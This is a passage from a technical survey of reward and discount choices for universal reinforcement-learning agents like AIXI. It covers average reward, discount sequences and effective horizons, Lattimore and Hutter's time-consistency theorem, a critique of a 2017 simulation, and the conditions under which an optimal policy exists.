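A related condition is *ergodicity*, which holds when the average reward over time in one long run equals the average across many runs at a single step (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, 2026). It fails if, for example, a coin toss at the start decides whether all later rewards are 0 or 1. The average across many runs is then 1/2 at each step, but each run's own average is 0 or 1. When ergodicity fails, an agent that maximises the expected average may choose a policy that does badly in most individual runs.

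Where such conditions hold, there is a good case for average reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, authors of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, argue that it should be the default objective and that the discount factor should not be part of the problem definition. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* motivates average reward by questioning whether, with a truly infinite future, an event should matter more because it comes earlier. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) describes average reward as especially suitable for real-world tasks because it captures long-term behaviour better.

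The average also does well in Hutter's holiday example, where the agent works for one day and rests for one, works for two and rests for four, works for three and rests for nine, and so on. After 10 rounds it has rested on 385 of 440 days, for an average reward of 0.875. After 100 rounds the average is about 0.985, and it converges to 1, the highest possible value. Working forever gives an average of 0, so an agent that maximises the long-run average would avoid the immortal agent's mistake.

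We cannot assume that the necessary conditions hold for a universal agent, because AIXI's states never recur. Hutter notes that the real world is not ergodic either, since losing an arm, for example, is irreversible.

### Geometric discounting for comparison

In the waiting example, if the agent discounts each step of delay by a factor γ (*geometric discounting*), the plan to choose b at step k is worth γ^(k−1) · (k − 1)/k at step 1.

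| Step at which the agent chooses b | Reward | Value for γ = 0.9 | Value for γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.750 | **0.547** | 0.643 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.525 | **0.652** |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.492 | 0.645 |
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.456 | 0.630 |

The agent chooses b at step 4 if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and at step 5 if it is 0.95. Waiting from step k to step k + 1 is worthwhile if γ · k/(k + 1) exceeds (k − 1)/k, which simplifies to k < 1/√(1 − γ). This threshold is about 3.2 for 0.9 and 4.5 for 0.95. It does not change as time passes, so the agent still wants to choose b when it reaches the planned step.

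The drawback is that the agent earns less than it could have, with rewards of 0.75 and 0.8. A factor closer to 1 reduces this loss but lengthens the wait. For γ = 0.999, the agent chooses b at step 32 and earns about 0.97. As γ approaches 1, the wait grows without bound, so Hutter concludes that one has to fix a value below 1 in advance, and asks how to choose it.

The objectives can also each have a clear but different best action. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses among three actions. With a horizon of five steps, the first is best because it yields a total of 6 and the others yield nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second is best, with a discounted total of 59.0, compared with 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. The third has the highest long-run average, 11 per step.

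An uncertain lifetime can justify a particular γ. If the agent survives each step with probability γ, its expected total reward equals the geometrically discounted sum, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes for a robot that can break down. This answers the objection that the lifetime is unknown, if the risk is constant and somebody can estimate it. Otherwise, as Hutter points out, discounting replaces the arbitrary lifetime m with another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 20 for γ = 0.95.

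## Discount sequences and effective horizons

A *discount sequence* γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … gives each time step its own non-negative weight, and the agent multiplies the reward at step k by γₖ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed the sum of the weights, so any sequence with a finite sum keeps the total finite. Geometric weights are one example, but some other sequences have no built-in time scale like the geometric 1/(1 − γ).

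Each discount weight applies to a fixed time step, regardless of when the agent is planning. In the sequence 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, the reward at step 3 has a weight of 1/12 whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 3.

### Tail weight and normalised value

As before, Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t on, or the *tail weight*, and the normalised value of a reward sequence at step t is

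Vₜ = (γₜ rₜ + γₜ₊₁ rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ

and the value of a policy is the expectation of this quantity.

Dividing by the tail weight Γₜ doesn't change the agent's choice, because Γₜ is the same for every policy it compares at step t. For example, if two policies have discounted totals of 0.03 and 0.02 and the tail weight is 0.05, their values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first policy still ranks higher.

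Dividing by the tail weight matters when we compare values at different times. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so the weights from step t onward sum to 1/t. The agent's discounted future reward is 0.1 at step 10 and 0.001 at step 1,000, although its prospects are the same. The normalised value is 1 at both steps. Hutter notes in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that without normalisation the values go to zero for every policy in every environment. The gap between the best and worst policies would also vanish, so even an agent that learned nothing would appear to approach the optimum.

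*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) also requires the tail weight to be positive at every step, so that the agent never stops valuing future rewards. A fixed lifetime m fails this condition. It gives each step up to m a weight of 1 and each later step a weight of 0. V₁ is then the average reward over the lifetime, but after step m the tail weight is 0, so the value is undefined.

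### The half-weight horizon

An *effective horizon* is the number of steps ahead that carry a given share of the remaining weight. Hutter sets that share at one half, so his horizon at step t is the smallest h for which Γₜ₊ₕ is at most half of Γₜ. He calculates it for five kinds of discount. The last two columns below give the horizon in steps for a lifetime of m = 2,000, a geometric factor of γ = 0.95 and a power discount with ε = 1/2.

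| Discount | Weight of step t | Tail weight Γₜ | Half-weight horizon | At step 10 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t + 1)/2 | 996 | 501 |
| Geometric | γ^t | γ^t/(1 − γ) | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1/t | t | 10 | 1,000 |
| Power | t^(−1−ε) | about t^(−ε)/ε | about (2^(1/ε) − 1) · t | about 30 | about 3,000 |
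| Near-harmonic | 1/(t (ln t)²) | about 1/ln t | about t² | about 80 | about 1 million |

The formulas in the last two rows are approximations for large t.

For the geometric row, the weights from step t on sum to Γₜ = γ^t · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^t/(1 − γ). The ratio Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ is therefore γ^h, which does not depend on t. Setting it equal to 1/2 gives h = ln 2/ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.95 this is 0.693/0.0513, or about 13.5, so the agent needs 14 steps to cover at least half of the remaining weight.

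The quadratic row uses the identity 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1). In the sum of the weights from step t on, each subtracted term cancels the first term of the next weight, which leaves Γₜ = 1/t. The ratio Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ is then t/(t + h), which equals 1/2 when h = t, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age.

The same two ratios show how much of the remaining weight falls on the next 10, 100 or 1,000 rewards:

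| Rewards covered | Geometric (γ = 0.95), any step | Quadratic, step 10 | Quadratic, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 10 | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| Next 100 | 99.4% | 91% | 9% |
| Next 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% |

At step 10 the two agents weight future rewards fairly similarly. At step 1,000 the geometric agent still puts almost all its weight on the next hundred rewards, while the quadratic agent puts less than a tenth of its weight on them.

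This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step is offered a single chance to receive nothing for 100 steps and then 1 at every later step. The value of accepting is Γₜ₊₁₀₀/Γₜ, and the value of refusing is 0.5. For the geometric agent, the value of accepting is 0.006, so it refuses no matter when the offer comes. For the quadratic agent, the value is t/(t + 100), which is 0.09 at step 10 and 0.91 at step 1,000, so it refuses before step 100 and accepts after it.

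### Other ways to measure the horizon

A common rule of thumb for the horizon under geometric discounting is 1/(1 − γ), which *Universal Intelligence* calls the effective horizon. For γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 and the half-weight horizon is 13.5. The next 20 rewards carry about 64 per cent of the total weight.

The rule of thumb is a case of what Hutter calls the *quasi-horizon*, Γₜ/γₜ, the number of steps the remaining weight would cover if every step counted as much as the present one. For geometric discounts with γ close to 1, the half-weight horizon is about 0.69 times the quasi-horizon, so it makes little difference which one we use. For the near-harmonic discount, the quasi-horizon grows like t · ln t and the half-weight horizon like t². At step 1,000, the quasi-horizon is about 6,900 steps and the half-weight horizon is about a million.

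The share of one half is also a convention. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight, for any chosen ε. Kim and Lee (2026) use the same definition in *A Model-Free Universal AI* to cut off an infinite calculation with an error of at most ε. For ε = 0.01, the geometric agent with γ = 0.95 has to look 90 steps ahead. The quadratic agent has to look ahead 99 times its age, or 990 steps at step 10, because its weights fall off slowly.

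A horizon can also grow more slowly than the agent's age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists the weights e^(−√t)/√t as subgeometric, and with these weights the horizon grows roughly with the square root of t. The half-weight horizon is about 5 steps at step 10 and about 44 at step 1,000.

### Arguments for a growing horizon

Any fixed horizon is too short for some task, as the earlier comparison of tic-tac-toe and chess illustrated. With a quadratic discount, the agent's horizon eventually exceeds any given length. An agent cannot get the same result by raising its geometric factor γ as it ages because, as Hutter points out, doing so would make it inconsistent.

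A growing horizon also removes the need to choose a time scale for all tasks in advance. If γ had to be chosen, a measure of intelligence would give different scores for different values of it. *Universal Intelligence* seeks a single definition with no free parameter, and considers the quadratic discount a promising candidate.

Power discounts, which the quadratic discount closely approximates, also don't depend on the length of a step. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* calls them scale invariant. If an engineer divides every step into ten, an agent at step t is now at step 10t, and its horizon of about 10t short steps covers the same amount of time as before. To preserve a geometric agent's horizon, the engineer would have to change γ from 0.95 to about 0.9949.

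Hutter and Lattimore also appeal to human behaviour. Hutter suggests that people of age k usually don't plan for more than perhaps the next k years, and Lattimore and Hutter say that people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older. These observations show at most that a growing horizon is familiar, not that it is best for an artificial agent, and human planning has other causes, such as a limited lifespan.

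Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions*, added support for arbitrary discount sequences to the AIXIjs software, so the effect can be observed in simulation. They used an approximation of AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. With a power discount, their agent at first took an immediate reward, then switched to the far-sighted policy at around step 100 as its horizon grew.

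Hutter also proposed a more extreme discount, in which the weight of step k is 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. The weights still have a finite sum, but the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. He favoured this choice because a designer who wanted a more short-sighted agent could still get one by shrinking the later rewards. But no program can compute the weights exactly, and they do not fall steadily. The number 2^1000 has a much shorter description than most numbers of similar size, so the agent would care far more about the reward at step 2^1000 than about those at most nearby steps. In his 2006 paper, Hutter recommends the quadratic discount.

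### Arguments against it

A horizon that starts small makes a young agent very short-sighted. At step 1, the quadratic discount puts half of the total weight on the first reward. Suppose the agent's first choice is between a reward of 1 followed by nothing forever and a reward of 0.4 at every step. The first option has a value of 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the agent takes the single reward and gets nothing afterward. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 values the options at 0.05 and 0.4, so it sensibly chooses the second. The quadratic agent's half-weight horizon is shorter than the geometric agent's until step 14.

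Hutter recognised this problem in 2000. He thought a horizon proportional to age might serve all practical needs, but he felt "uncomfortable" with limiting the horizon from the beginning. Starting the count later, with weights of 1/((k + c)(k + c + 1)) for some large c, makes the horizon t + c, but this again requires someone to choose a time scale, c.

The choice of c is related to a more general weakness, which is that a quadratic agent's behaviour depends on when its clock started. Resetting an experienced agent's clock to step 1 would make it short-sighted again, whereas a geometric agent would behave as before. Power discounts also have a free parameter, the exponent. The horizon is about 3 times the agent's age for ε = 1/2 and about 1,000 times its age for ε = 0.1, so the designer still has to choose a multiple of the age, rather than a fixed number of steps.

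Growing horizons also make planning harder. To cover half of the remaining weight, an agent with quadratic discounting must look 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and a million steps ahead at step one million. *UGAE* (2023) describes the choice of discount in practical reinforcement learning as a trade-off. Weights that fall too quickly bias the value estimates and keep the agent from planning far enough ahead. If the weights fall too slowly, the estimates vary widely, because distant rewards affect them strongly even though those rewards are often irrelevant to the present decision.

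Geometric discounting also allows simpler policies. In a known Markov decision process, an agent with geometric discounting can act optimally by following a fixed rule that picks an action from the current state. Hutter notes that under other discounts the optimal policy generally changes over time. Even in a world with only a few states, the agent may have to take its age into account.

Whether quadratic or geometric discounting is better for learning depends on the class of environments and the kind of optimality required. Hutter shows that quadratic weights allow an agent to learn to act optimally in Markov decision processes where some policy visits every state infinitely often, but geometric weights do not. Lattimore and Hutter prove that in the class of all deterministic computable environments, a weaker kind of optimality is possible with a geometric discount but not with the quadratic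 one. Kim and Lee assume geometric discounting for their main results and extend them only to discounts with a bounded horizon.

### Average and discounted value in the long run

Hutter's 2006 paper shows that discounting and long-run averaging are closely connected. He compares the long-run average of an infinite reward sequence with the limit of its discounted value Vₜ as t grows. He assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the discount weights never increase over time. He proves the results for a given reward sequence and says that they can be generalised to probabilistic environments.

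Hutter's "General Discounting versus Average Reward" proves that if the average reward and the discounted value Vₜ both have limits over time, those limits are equal, whatever the rewards and however quickly the discount weights fall. Hutter finds this somewhat surprising. With γ = 0.95, for instance, Vₜ depends almost entirely on the next hundred rewards, while the average covers the agent's whole history.

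For geometric discounting, the result follows from a short calculation. The present value is a weighted average of the next reward and the value one step later, Vₜ = (1 − γ) · rₜ + γ · Vₜ₊₁, so rₜ = (Vₜ − γ · Vₜ₊₁)/(1 − γ). If Vₜ converges to α, the right-hand side converges to (α − γα)/(1 − γ) = α. The rewards therefore converge to α, and so does their average. The general proof is harder because, when the horizon grows, the value can converge even if the rewards do not.

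The theorem compares two measures of the same reward sequence, not the policies that maximise them. In the earlier example, the geometric agent refuses to go without reward for 100 steps. It earns 0.5 at every step from then on, so both measures approach 0.5. If it had waited through those 100 steps, both would have approached 1. An agent can therefore maximise its discounted value at every step and still get only half the long-run average reward it could have had.

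The condition that weights never increase is necessary. Suppose rewards alternate between 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, and the discount gives positive weight only to even steps. The discounted value is always 0, but the average reward approaches 1/2.

Often only one of the limits exists. Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the quasi-horizon Γₜ/γₜ grows compared with t:

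- If it grows at least in proportion to t, the existence of a limit for the average guarantees one for the discounted value. This covers the power and near-harmonic discounts.
- If it grows at most in proportion to t, the existence of a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average. This covers the power and geometric discounts.

Power discounts, including the quadratic one, meet both conditions. With these discounts, either both limits exist or neither does. Hutter also proves that for any discount that fails one of the conditions, some sequence of rewards has the first limit but not the second.

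A sequence of lengthening runs shows how the discounted limit can fail. The reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for three, 0 for four and so on. Each run is only one step longer than the last, so the runs become very short compared with the time that has passed, and the average reward approaches 1/2. For example, the run of 99 ones that begins at step 4,852 raises the average only from 0.495 to 0.505.

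For a geometric agent with γ = 0.95, the next 99 steps carry almost all of the weight. Its value is above 0.99 at step 4,852, where a run of 99 ones begins, and below 0.01 at step 4,951, where a run of 100 zeros begins. Later runs are even longer, so the value keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1 and has no limit. A quadratic agent at step 4,852 has a horizon of 4,852 steps, which includes dozens of runs, so its value is within 0.01 of 1/2 and gets closer as the agent ages.

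The average instead fails to settle in the earlier sequence of doubling runs (1 once, 0 twice, 1 four times and so on), because each run is about as long as all the previous ones together. The value under the quadratic discount does not settle either. Each new run takes up half of the remaining weight, the next run a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so the value is 2/3 at the start of every run of ones and 1/3 at the start of every run of zeros. With the near-harmonic discount, the horizon grows fast enough to include more and more of these runs. At step 2^20, about one million, the run starting there carries only about 5 per cent of the remaining weight. This share keeps shrinking, and the discounted value settles at 1/2.

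## Time-consistent discounting: when an agent keeps to its plan

An agent with a quadratic discount never has a reason to revise its plans, even though it looks further ahead as it ages, because its discount weights belong to fixed time steps. An agent whose horizon always has the same length assigns weights to delays from the present instead, so it may change its plan at every step.

The discount sequences in the last section give each time step a fixed weight. A *sliding* discount instead weights each reward by how far in the future it is, so the weight of a particular time step changes as the agent approaches it. The moving horizon is a sliding discount that gives a weight of 1 to the next h rewards and 0 to all others.

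The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrated the distinction with the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. As the date approaches, the weight he gives it stays the same if he values it because that day is his birthday, but will probably rise if he discounts it because the day is far off.

### A preference reversal

*Hyperbolic* discounting gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted. Suppose κ = 1 and the agent can take a reward of 0.5 at step 11 or wait for a reward of 0.8 at step 13. The table shows how the agent values the two rewards from different steps.

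| Present step | 0.5 at step 11 | 0.8 at step 13 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5/11 = 0.045 | 0.8/13 = 0.062 | Later |
| 8 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | 0.8/6 = 0.133 | Later |
| 9 | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | 0.8/5 = 0.160 | Earlier |
| 11 | 0.5/1 = 0.500 | 0.8/3 = 0.267 | Earlier |

Until step 9, the agent plans to wait. It then changes its plan, although it has learned nothing new, because two extra steps matter little when the delay is already ten steps but matter a great deal when there would otherwise be no delay.

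People show the same pattern. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces both choices if κ is above 0.1 per day.

Geometric discounting cannot produce these preference reversals, because two extra steps always multiply a reward's weight by γ². With γ = 0.9, the later reward in the table counts as 0.8 · 0.81 = 0.648, compared with 0.5 for the earlier one, so the agent prefers the later reward at every step. With γ = 0.7, the later reward counts as 0.392, so the agent always prefers the earlier one.

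Strotz studied a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider the plan at any moment. He proved that, if the discount depends on delay, the person will keep to the original plan at every review only if the discount rate is constant. In this "harmony case", to use his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. He did not regard changing the plan in the other cases as an error of reasoning, since it isn't rational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one.

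### The theorem of Lattimore and Hutter

Strotz assumed that the same sliding discount applies at every moment. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use an entirely different list of weights at each step. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. This weight depends only on t if the weights are fixed, and only on the delay t − k if the discount is sliding.

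They call such a family of weights *time-consistent* if, in every environment, the weights of different steps always recommend the same policies for the choices still to come. Their theorem, which they first stated in 2011, gives an exact condition. The family is time-consistent if and only if for every step k there is a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

As time passes, the agent may change its future weights only by multiplying them all by a common factor, which keeps their proportions the same.

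The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by αₖ multiplies the value of every policy by αₖ, which leaves their order unchanged.

Lattimore and Hutter show that this condition is necessary by constructing an environment in which any other family leads to a reversal. If the proportions change, the weights of some two future steps have one ratio at step 1 and another at step k. The environment offers a reward of 1 at the later of these two steps or a reward of r at the earlier one, where r is halfway between the two ratios. In the hyperbolic example, the weight of step 13 divided by that of step 11 is 11/13, or about 0.85, as seen from step 1, and 1/3 as seen from step 11, so r is about 0.59. At step 1 the agent prefers to wait, since 0.85 is more than 0.59, but at step 11 it prefers the earlier reward, since 0.33 is less than 0.59. A separate argument covers weights of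 zero.

Time consistency requires an agent to keep to its plan in every environment, so a time-inconsistent discount can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a moving horizon is time-inconsistent but harmless in most games.

### Why geometric and quadratic discounts are consistent

Geometric weights satisfy the condition whether they are fixed or sliding. The sliding weight γ^(t−k) equals γ^(1−k) · γ^(t−1), which is the weight from step 1 multiplied by αₖ = γ^(1−k). Moving the weights along with the agent therefore only rescales them.

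No other sliding discount has this property. With a sliding discount, the agent at step 2 gives step t + 1 the weight that it gave to step t at step 1. By the theorem, this weight is also α₂ times the weight that it gave to step t + 1 at step 1. At step 1, each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by the constant 1/α₂. This is Strotz's result in discrete time.

Fixed weights of any shape are consistent, as Hutter noted in 2006, because the agent uses the same list throughout and αₖ is always 1. Normalising the quadratic weights only changes αₖ to k, so they remain consistent.

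The quadratic agent's growing horizon is already part of its first plan. At step 1, it weights step 2 a third as heavily as step 1, but step 101 98 per cent as heavily as step 100. It therefore plans to be patient around step 100, and when it gets there, the ratio is still 98 per cent.

The same weights make an agent inconsistent if they depend on the delay from the current step instead of the step number. Suppose a second agent gives a delay of d steps the weight 1/((d + 1)(d + 2)). At step 1 its weights are identical to those of the quadratic agent, so in the earlier example both agents prefer the reward of 0.8 at step 13 (0.8/182 = 0.0044) to the reward of 0.5 at step 11 (0.5/132 = 0.0038). At step 11, the quadratic agent compares the same two values and waits. The second agent now compares 0.8/12 = 0.067 with 0.5/2 = 0.25 and takes the earlier reward.

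This also explains why an agent cannot raise its geometric factor as it ages and stay time-consistent. Suppose it uses γ = 0.9 at step 1 and γ = 0.95 at step 50. At step 1 it gives step 70 about 35 per cent of the weight of step 60, but at step 50 it gives step 70 about 60 per cent. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies such agents and treats them as pursuing a different objective at each step. A designer who wants an agent to grow more patient and stay time-consistent has to decide in advance how much the weight falls from each step to the next.

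Time consistency is a weak requirement. A fixed lifetime also meets it, despite the disadvantages described earlier, and so does a geometric discount that is far too steep for the task.

### Small inconsistencies

A program that rounds its weights or looks only N steps ahead doesn't satisfy the condition exactly. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small deviations cause only small losses. The loss is the reward the agent loses, valued with the weights of step 1, by acting at each step on that step's preferences instead of following its original plan. Apart from an arbitrarily small error, it is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next, up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly count. They also construct environments in which the loss almost reaches this bound.

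For an agent with fixed weights that looks N steps ahead, the bound is roughly the total weight of steps N to 2N. With γ = 0.95 and weights that add up to 1, this is about 0.24 for N = 10 and 0.006 for N = 100. With a moving horizon that gives each of the next h rewards a weight of 1/h, the bound is about 1 however large h is.

The bound also guarantees little about an old agent with a quadratic discount, because it uses the weights of step 1. At step 10,000, a 100-step search covers only 1 per cent of the remaining weight.

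### When the agent knows that its preferences will change

An agent that wrongly assumes it will keep to its plan can do very badly, as the waiting example showed. Strotz described two better strategies for a person who expects to change his mind. The first is to remove the later choice or attach a penalty to it. Strotz's paper opens with Odysseus's request to be tied up, and Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours his alcohol away in the morning because he expects to be short-sighted in the evening. The second strategy is to choose the best plan among those he will carry out.

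Lattimore and Hutter develop the second strategy as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses one action and values the whole reward sequence using the weights for its own step. In their example, the player at step 1 gives the first three rewards weights of 2, 1 and 2, and the player at step 2 gives the second and third rewards weights of 3 and 1.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
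|---|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it aims for a value of 9. But at step 2 it prefers to take the 3, so it ends up with a value of 5 by its original standard. An agent that foresees this change in preference stops immediately and gets 8.

Working backwards from the end produces a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy under which no player can gain by changing only its own action, whatever has happened before. An infinite game has no last step to start from, so Lattimore and Hutter set all rewards after step n to zero, find an equilibrium for each n, and select a sequence of these policies that agree over longer and longer periods. The limit is an equilibrium of the original game because very late rewards carry almost no weight. The argument requires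 the same assumptions as their proof that an optimal policy exists. *Being serious about non-commitment* looks for equilibria of this kind in continuous time.

Such an agent doesn't behave like one that maximises discounted reward with different weights. In another of their examples, chance puts the agent in one of two situations, and in both it can choose between 4 immediately and the sequence 1, 1, 3. In one situation, a later player would give in to a tempting reward before the 3, so the agent takes the 4. In the other, the temptation is weaker and the agent chooses the sequence. No single list of weights could produce both choices, because it would have to rank the same two reward sequences in opposite orders.

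The main difficulty is that the game can have several equilibria. Lattimore and Hutter consider a version of the waiting example in which the reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, and the agent counts only the next two rewards. In one equilibrium, the players at odd steps would take the reward and those at even steps would wait, so the agent gets 1/2. In the other, the roles are reversed and the agent gets 2/3. Both are better than waiting forever. The first player would prefer the second equilibrium, but the theory has no general rule for choosing between them, which Lattimore and Hutter see as a further reason to use consistent discounts.

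### The 2017 experiment

Lamont and colleagues simulated how different discounts affect an agent that knows its environment, so learning could not explain any change in its behaviour. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take a reward of 4 or advance along a route that gave no reward until the sixth consecutive move, which gave 1,000. Always taking the small reward yielded a total of 792, compared with 33,000 for always following the route.

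The agent planned with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures. For geometric and hyperbolic discounting, it looked 10 steps ahead and used 10,000 samples. The researchers recorded its plan at each step and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one the previous step's plan had specified.

Geometric discounting produced no inconsistent actions for any γ from 0.1 to 1. For hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. In the conference version of their paper, they report that the agent followed the long route for κ below 1.8 and collected small rewards from 1.8 upwards. (The longer version reverses these ranges, which cannot be right, since a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted.) The agent's plans and actions diverged only at κ = 1.8, where at every step it planned to take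 one more small reward and then start the route, but never started. Above 1.8 it was short-sighted but consistent, since it neither followed the route nor planned to.

For a power discount with weights t^(−1.01), the researchers used 100,000 samples and a depth of 7, the minimum needed to see the large reward. At around step 100, the agent gradually switched from small rewards to the route, alternating between the two before it followed only the route. It earned 15,412 in total and was consistent throughout.

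Lamont and colleagues conclude that the behaviour matched the theory, given suitable search settings. But their published rewards and weights suggest that the planner strongly influenced both main results. With κ = 1.8, starting the route immediately is worth 1,000/10 = 100, while taking a reward of 4 first and then starting is worth about 4 + 85 = 89, so an exact planner would start immediately. With a search depth of 10, an exact planner would begin to procrastinate only at a κ of about 8, far outside the range tested.

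The power-discounting agent should also have started immediately. At step 1, the route is worth about 164, against 144 for taking one small reward first and about 10 for taking only small rewards over the seven steps. The agent's discount was already far-sighted at step 1, when these weights give a half-weight horizon of around 10^30 steps. The growing horizon therefore cannot by itself explain why the agent switched at around step 100.

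The researchers attributed erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5, where the large reward is worth 31 and an endless series of small ones only 8, to inaccurate search. They also compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier, because the search depth distorted the later parts of the plans. Their count could therefore have missed conflicts with older plans. Since the environment is deterministic and offers two actions, a search of 10 steps has only 1,024 action sequences. Checking all of them would show which results come from the discounts and which from the sampling.

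## Which reward and discount assumptions make an optimal policy exist, and how computable it is

Time consistency means that an optimal plan stays optimal later, but it does not guarantee that an optimal plan exists. In the waiting example, an undiscounted agent has no optimal plan, because whenever it plans to choose b, waiting one more step would be better.

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that every environment has an optimal policy under three conditions:

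- The agent has finitely many actions and possible observations.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The discount weights have a finite sum.

### Why some policy reaches the maximum

Under these conditions no policy's discounted total can exceed the sum of the weights, so the values of all policies have a least upper bound. The proof must show that some policy reaches this bound, because values can approach a least upper bound without reaching it, as the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … approaches 1.

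Lattimore and Hutter treat two policies as close if they choose the same actions for a long time. Policies that agree on every history through step t produce the same rewards up to that step with the same probabilities, so their discounted totals can differ by at most Γₜ₊₁, the tail weight after step t. The tail weight shrinks to zero because the weights have a finite sum. Close policies therefore have nearly equal values, which means the value is a *continuous* function of the policy.

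The agent also has only finitely many ways to act in the first t steps. With two actions and two percepts, for example, its first three actions can depend on 21 histories, so there are 2^21 (about two million) combinations of choices.

Take an infinite sequence of policies whose values approach the upper bound. Infinitely many of them must make the same first choice. Among these, infinitely many must also make the same choices at step 2, and so on. The shared choices define a limit policy, and for any number of steps, some policies in the sequence agree with it for that long. By continuity, its value equals the upper bound, so it is optimal. *Compactness* guarantees that such a limit exists, and Lattimore and Hutter use the general theorem that a continuous function on a compact space has a maximum.

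In the undiscounted waiting example, the limit policy also exists, but it waits forever and earns nothing, while the policies that approach it earn almost 1. Continuity fails because every step has the same weight, so a difference in the distant future matters as much as one now.

### What happens without each assumption

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best action even for a single step. If action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action is worse than the next one. Lattimore and Hutter note that one would then have to use an *ε-optimal* policy, whose value after every history is within a chosen margin ε of the upper bound.

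The limit on observations is less important for existence. An optimal policy still exists with infinitely many possible observations, because an agent with finitely many actions can pick the best one after each history, and discounting makes the distant future contribute almost nothing. The proof above would not work as it stands, though, because the agent would have infinitely many ways to act by step 2.

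If rewards are unbounded, they can grow fast enough to cancel the discount. Suppose step k has a weight of 0.95^k, and choosing b at that step in the waiting example gives a reward of (k − 1)/k divided by 0.95^k, which is about 167 at step 100. The discounted reward is again (k − 1)/k, so the agent has no best time to choose b.

Lattimore and Hutter also allow some weights with an infinite sum, such as hyperbolic ones, if the expected remaining discounted reward goes to zero over time. This condition restricts the environments instead of the discount. The convergence must be uniform, meaning that for any chosen positive amount, there is a single step after which every policy expects less than that amount. The 2011 paper requires only that the remaining reward go to zero for each policy separately, which is too weak. The waiting example meets that condition with all weights equal to 1, since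 an agent gets nothing after choosing b, and nothing at all if it never chooses b. With bounded rewards and a finite sum of weights, the convergence is always uniform, because no policy can collect more than the tail weight.

Lattimore and Hutter warn that without any such condition, even ε-optimal policies may not exist. Suppose an agent can choose how many steps k to wait, and then gets a reward of 1 on each of the next k steps and nothing afterwards. Every policy earns a finite total, but the totals have no upper limit, so for any policy there is another that earns more by over ε.

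In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, an optimal policy can exist even when the value is not continuous in the policy. Suppose the agent can stay in a state for a reward of 0 or leave for a single reward of 1, and it leaves with probability p at each step. Without discounting, its expected total reward is 1 for every positive p but 0 for p = 0. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that such jumps can occur only at policies that give some action probability 0. If rewards are non-negative, the value is continuous at the optimal policies. The result does not apply to AIXI, because its states never recur.

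### Continuous utility functions

The existence proof relies on discounted rewards only to ensure that the distant future matters little. Wyeth and Hutter therefore replace the reward sum with a general utility function that assigns a number to each complete history. They also assign utilities to histories that stop, because an environment whose percept probabilities sum to less than one may stop producing percepts. They show that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function.

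Here, a utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the lowest and highest utilities among all continuations of its first n steps both converge to the history's own utility as n grows. A long enough beginning of a history then almost determines its utility.

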